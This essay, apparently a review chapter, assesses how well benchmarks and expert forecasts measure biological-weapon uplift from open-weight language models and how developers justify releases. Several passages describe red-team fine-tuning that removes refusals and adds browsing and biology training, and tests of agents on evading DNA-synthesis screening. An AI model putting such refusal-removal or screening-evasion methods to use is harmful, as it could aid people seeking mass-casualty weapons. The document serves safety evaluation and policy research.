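Researchers lack data on the whole chain, so they have asked experts to judge it. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change in thirteen scenarios for what AI could do.

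In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists on the VCT. Most participants did not expect a model to do so before 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already had.

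The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, governments required the leading models to stay closed, developers added protection against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. The experts assessed these safeguards together, so the drop does not show how much keeping the weights closed would contribute.

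A fivefold rise in risk suggests that the experts saw knowledge and troubleshooting as a serious obstacle. If the model changed only one stage, that stage's probability of success could have been at most 0.2 beforehand, as in the second row of the invented example. But the experts may have had more than one stage in mind, since a model that matched top virologists years earlier than expected would probably also be better at planning and many other tasks. Their answer may therefore combine the effect of virology skill with what such a result would imply about AI progress in general.

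A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute casts doubt on the 1.5% figure. The institute questioned 77 people in connection with the laboratory trial, after o3 had met the VCT condition. Their median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The surveys are not directly comparable, because the respondents were different and the later definition also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have known about o3's result. But if experts believed that such a score meant a fivefold increase in risk, the later estimate should probably have been higher.

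The two groups' answers are also hard to reconcile. In the later survey, respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. That fivefold gain raised their median risk estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The earlier panel had attached a larger increase to a score on a question-and-answer test, although one would expect direct evidence from the laboratory to count for more.

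Such judgements can rarely be checked against an outcome, but forecasts of the trial can, and the specialists did poorly. The median virologist predicted that 30% of novices would complete all three core tasks with the internet and 40% with models. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, so their larger error could partly be chance, but the results give no reason to trust specialists more on this question.

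Of the 65 people who estimated the wider risk again after learning the trial's outcome, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a limited response could be reasonable, since the trial covered only part of the chain of steps towards a weapon and respondents expected later models to help more. But it does show that their estimates depended only loosely on the best available measurement of uplift.

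Events also cannot soon show whether the annual risk is closer to 0.3% or 1.5%. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% at the lower figure and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would do little to show which is closer. The surveys are useful evidence of what informed people believe and which findings would worry them, but weak evidence of how much a high VCT score adds to the risk. The evidence is weaker still for the early open-weight models, most of which have no published VCT score.

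## What release decisions can such scores support?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can use a hazardous-knowledge score in three ways. A low score might show that the model is harmless, a high score might show that it needs closer testing, and a score no higher than those of public models might show that its release adds little risk. OpenAI, Meta and Reflection relied on comparison with public models to assess their recent open-weight releases. However, the total risk can keep growing even if each release adds only a little.

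### Can a low score rule out danger?

A low score for an open-weight model applies only to the version its developer published. The more a user can add to that version with documents, a search tool or further training, the less reassuring the score is.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* tests how access to documents affects scores. Meta gave four open-weight models a set of LAB-Bench questions about findings that a person would normally have to look up in a particular scientific paper. The models answered once unaided and once with a tool that searches a collection of the right papers. Accuracy rose sharply with the tool, and this was the only LAB-Bench task in the assessment on which at least one model reached the level of human experts. The result agrees with the open-book experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, and it means that a low score without documents is weak evidence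 of how a model would perform if it could search the relevant papers.

OpenAI studied further training of gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with machine-learning skill, expert data and a multimillion-dollar computing budget.

1. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants, to make the model comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.
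2. They trained it to browse the web while it reasoned.
3. They trained it on biology material, including the WMDP biology and chemistry questions and a set of laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.
4. They tested the model before and after this training, and compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 and three open-weight models.

The released model scored zero on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it passed the approximate expert score of 20%, so the earlier zero was not a sign of ignorance. However, the model still scored below the experts on finding mistakes in protocols, even though the team had aimed part of the training at this weakness.

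Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Low scores are therefore easy to raise when they come from refusals or missing facts, but seem harder to raise in troubleshooting. The team warns that its training sets were small and its tools basic, so a better-equipped attacker might do more.

OpenAI had also cut several biology-related collections in the model's training text by about half. The model still did as well on biology tests as OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that cut. The team takes this as a hint that an attacker would gain little by training the model on the missing text. But halving the text on a subject is far milder than the near-complete removal that O'Brien and colleagues tried, so the finding does not apply to a model trained without any text on the subject.

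To rule out danger, a developer would have to remove the refusals, attach the tools, add the training and still find a low score. Few of the early open-weight models, apart from the very small ones, had low WMDP scores even before such changes. The newest models do not score low on the specialist tests either. *Beam Model Technical Report* covers 13 open-weight models, and the weakest of them scored 48.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which the median expert scores below 31%.

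### When should a high score trigger closer tests?

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024) proposes running cheap public tests first, then bringing in red-teamers, experts who try to get dangerous help out of the model. This sequence saves effort only if the public tests clear a good share of models and the experts would have cleared those models too.

The choice of threshold determines how many models it flags for closer testing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes human experts' WMDP scores, 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry, in its warning levels, called yellow lines. Of the 14 early open-weight models with scores on the shorter version of WMDP, 13 beat the experts in biology and 12 in chemistry. A threshold at the experts' biology score would have flagged all but the smallest Llama 2. A threshold of 75% would have flagged five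 models, which is more useful, but nobody has shown that models start to help attackers at 75% or at any other score.

The yellow lines also mix knowledge with refusals. The line for hazardous biological knowledge is 55%, which matches a plain average of four safety scores: 39.5% for WMDP (100 minus the experts' 60.5), 20% for a test of predicting toxicity (100 minus 80), and 80% each for refusing two sets of harmful requests. The chemistry line of 51.3% fits a similar average. If the framework does use this average, refusals make up half of the biology score. A model that answers 85% of the WMDP questions and 80% of the toxicity questions, and refuses 95% of harmful requests, would get (15 + 20 + 95 + 95) / 4 = 56%, just on the safe side of the line. The same model would get 9% once a user had trained the refusals away, so a trigger for open-weight models should leave refusals out.

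Even if a release decision relies on the knowledge score alone, the results of a simple test have to agree with those of more demanding ones. Meta ran four open-weight models through public and private tests, which allows a small check of that agreement. The scores are percentages, except in the last column. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges from professional-level competitions, and Meta counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts.

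| Model | WMDP-Bio | VCT, text-only | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | BioLP-bench | WMDP, cybersecurity | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 27.3 | 39.4 | 15.9 | 70.5 | 7 of 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 40.7 | 48.1 | 25.0 | 61.4 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 25.7 | 33.2 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 10 of 40 |
| CWM | 78.1 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 63.6 | 10 of 40 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP-Bio but 13 points apart on the VCT. CWM comes last on WMDP-Bio, as it does on the VCT and the pathogen test, but it comes second on BioLP-bench. In cybersecurity the order almost reverses. Llama 4 Maverick answered the most WMDP questions correctly and solved the fewest Cybench challenges, while gpt-oss-120b answered the fewest correctly and solved the most challenges. The difference between 7 and 11 challenges could be chance, four models are far too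 few to estimate a correlation, and none of these tests is expert red-teaming. Still, the results give little support to using WMDP scores to rank strong models by what they can do.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company's trigger works. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the major developers all tie their decisions to risk thresholds but differ substantially in how they turn a threshold into a test. The paper also reports that none of the developers' model reports assessed against the STREAM reporting standard met all its criteria for chemical and biological tests.

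### How do the newer open-weight models compare?

Comparing a new model with public ones rests on the argument that withholding it protects nobody if an attacker can already download an equally capable model. OpenAI, Meta and Reflection each made a version of this argument, supported by different amounts of testing.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of R1, and with Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. After the malicious training, gpt-oss-120b was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at finding errors in protocols. It was within the margin of error of all three other models on the long written questions and clearly ahead of them on TroubleshootingBench. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. On most tests, another open-weight model scored at or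 near the level that gpt-oss-120b reached without browsing or extra training.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not advance them substantially. They did not give the comparison models the same malicious training, so those models could probably score higher than they did. This strengthens the conclusion, since equal training would have shrunk any lead that gpt-oss-120b had.

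OpenAI also compared the altered model with o3, a baseline that does not change with each open release. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. The two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. This part of the argument depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

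Meta's case for releasing CWM was narrower. Meta found that CWM scored at or below the level of the other three models in the table above, and concluded that it added no frontier risk to what was already available. Meta did not test the model after malicious training, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It says it intends to test this in future assessments. The assumption is weak for open weights, because one skilled person can alter a model and publish the result for everyone else. For example, the hackathon participants who used an altered Llama 2 had not altered it themselves.

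Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models. The table sets some of its results on the text-only VCT beside those of earlier models.

| Model | Text-only VCT | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.6% (question set inferred) | 101 questions |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.3% | 101 questions |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7% | 101 questions |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 107 questions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.0% | 107 questions |
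| Beam | 52.0% | 107 questions |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5% | 107 questions |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 107 questions |
| Human experts | 21.1% | 107 questions |

The best open-weight score has roughly doubled, from 27% for Llama 4 Maverick to 56% for GLM-5.2, and Llama 4 Maverick probably outperformed every early Llama. All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the change. If each question contains five independent statements, as assumed earlier, Llama 4 Maverick judges about 77% of statements correctly and GLM-5.2 about 89%. The versions of the test also differ, which could explain a gap of a few points between the old and new results, but not a rise this large.

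On the chemistry part of WMDP, by contrast, Beam scored 62.4%, almost the same as the 62.3% of Llama 3 70B from April 2024, although Beam has seven times as many parameters. Both scores come from comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. GLM-5.3 reached 78.2% by the same method, and the weakest of the 13 models scored 58.6%. Reflection describes Beam's result as a sign of limited capabilities. Beam may know little chemistry for its size, or the method may miss much of what Beam could work out, because it leaves no room for reasoning. A developer who compared only these scores would find no progress between Llama 3 70B and Beam.

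Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which in its framework means that the model does not materially increase the threat relative to comparable open-weight models or materially change the balance between attack and defence. It based the rating on the test results and its small trial with novices, and also considered the practical barriers to misuse and the wide availability of similar models.

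Models with similar scores do not always pose similar risks. Wallace and colleagues point out that models can also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain, and in how often they invent facts. CWM, for example, scored only about two points lower than Qwen3-Coder on the VCT, although it has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion. A model one-fifteenth of the size puts much the same ability within reach of many more people, a difference that the scores do not measure.

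### How can small steps add up to a large risk?

Each open-weight release becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI justified gpt-oss-120b partly by comparing it with DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Qwen models, while accepting that it might add a small amount of capability. Meta then used three reference models for CWM, including gpt-oss-120b, which scored highest of the three on VCT. Reflection included gpt-oss-120b in its comparison for Beam, along with much stronger models from 2026. None of these companies had to assess how much the whole field had advanced since Llama 2.

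Statistical uncertainty makes the problem worse. In Meta's assessment, the 95% margin of error on the text-only VCT is about ±8 points. If two models have this margin and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a margin of √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points. A developer could therefore release a model that scored 10 points higher than the best public one and truthfully report no significant difference. Three such releases would raise the top score from 27% to 57%, slightly more than the gap between the scores of Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2. Comparing two models question by question would narrow the margin, but small gains would still go undetected.

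Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to a high or critical level without a clear jump in any one release. This requires a fixed reference point. A developer could compare each model with people who have only the internet, or with the open models available on a chosen date. It could also set in advance a capability level above which it would not publish weights, whatever its rivals had done.

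Companies have mostly not set such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. An explicit limit would at least make any weakening visible. The study grades written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

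### What do closer tests add?

A test can come closer to real work by asking a model to complete a task instead of answering a question about it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents that could write and run code, use biology software and, on two of the three tasks, search the web. The tasks were to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could join, disguise fragments from DNA suppliers' screening, and program a laboratory robot to join fragments. Each task corresponds to a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence.

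The human baseline came from biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, with partial credit, for the two open-weight models and one of the closed models.

| Task | Human experts | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (closed) |
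|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Evading DNA screening | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The open-weight models scored at least twice as high as the experts on every task, and they rarely refused. Three of the closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, refused every attempt at the screening task. However, the comparison puts the experts at a disadvantage because all three tasks required code, whereas a biologist would normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. Some of the experts lost marks through programming errors. Between 9 and 13 people attempted each task, and their scores varied widely.

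Tasks of this kind can reveal differences that question sets miss. In Reflection's assessment, Beam had the highest score of 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but came eleventh on both ABC-Bench tasks that Reflection used. Such tasks can also saturate, sometimes within months. On ABC-Bench, the newer test, 11 of the 13 models already solved all ten fragment-design problems at least once in three attempts.

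Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the robot's code, while a human assistant told it what was on the robot's deck and passed back any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 30%. The materials came from a commercial kit, and the model received the manufacturer's instructions. The experiment shows that code that looks good on screen can also work in a laboratory. It does not measure uplift, because it included no novices and no comparison group with only internet access.

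Two of the human trials described earlier involved similar work and had mixed results. Access to models greatly improved novices' designs of DNA fragments in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but brought no visible gain when novices assembled DNA by hand in Active Site's laboratory trial. The models and conditions differed, so the trials don't test whether a higher ABC-Bench score means more uplift. But they suggest that the score is a better guide to what people can do at a computer or with a liquid-handling robot than to what a novice can do at a laboratory bench.
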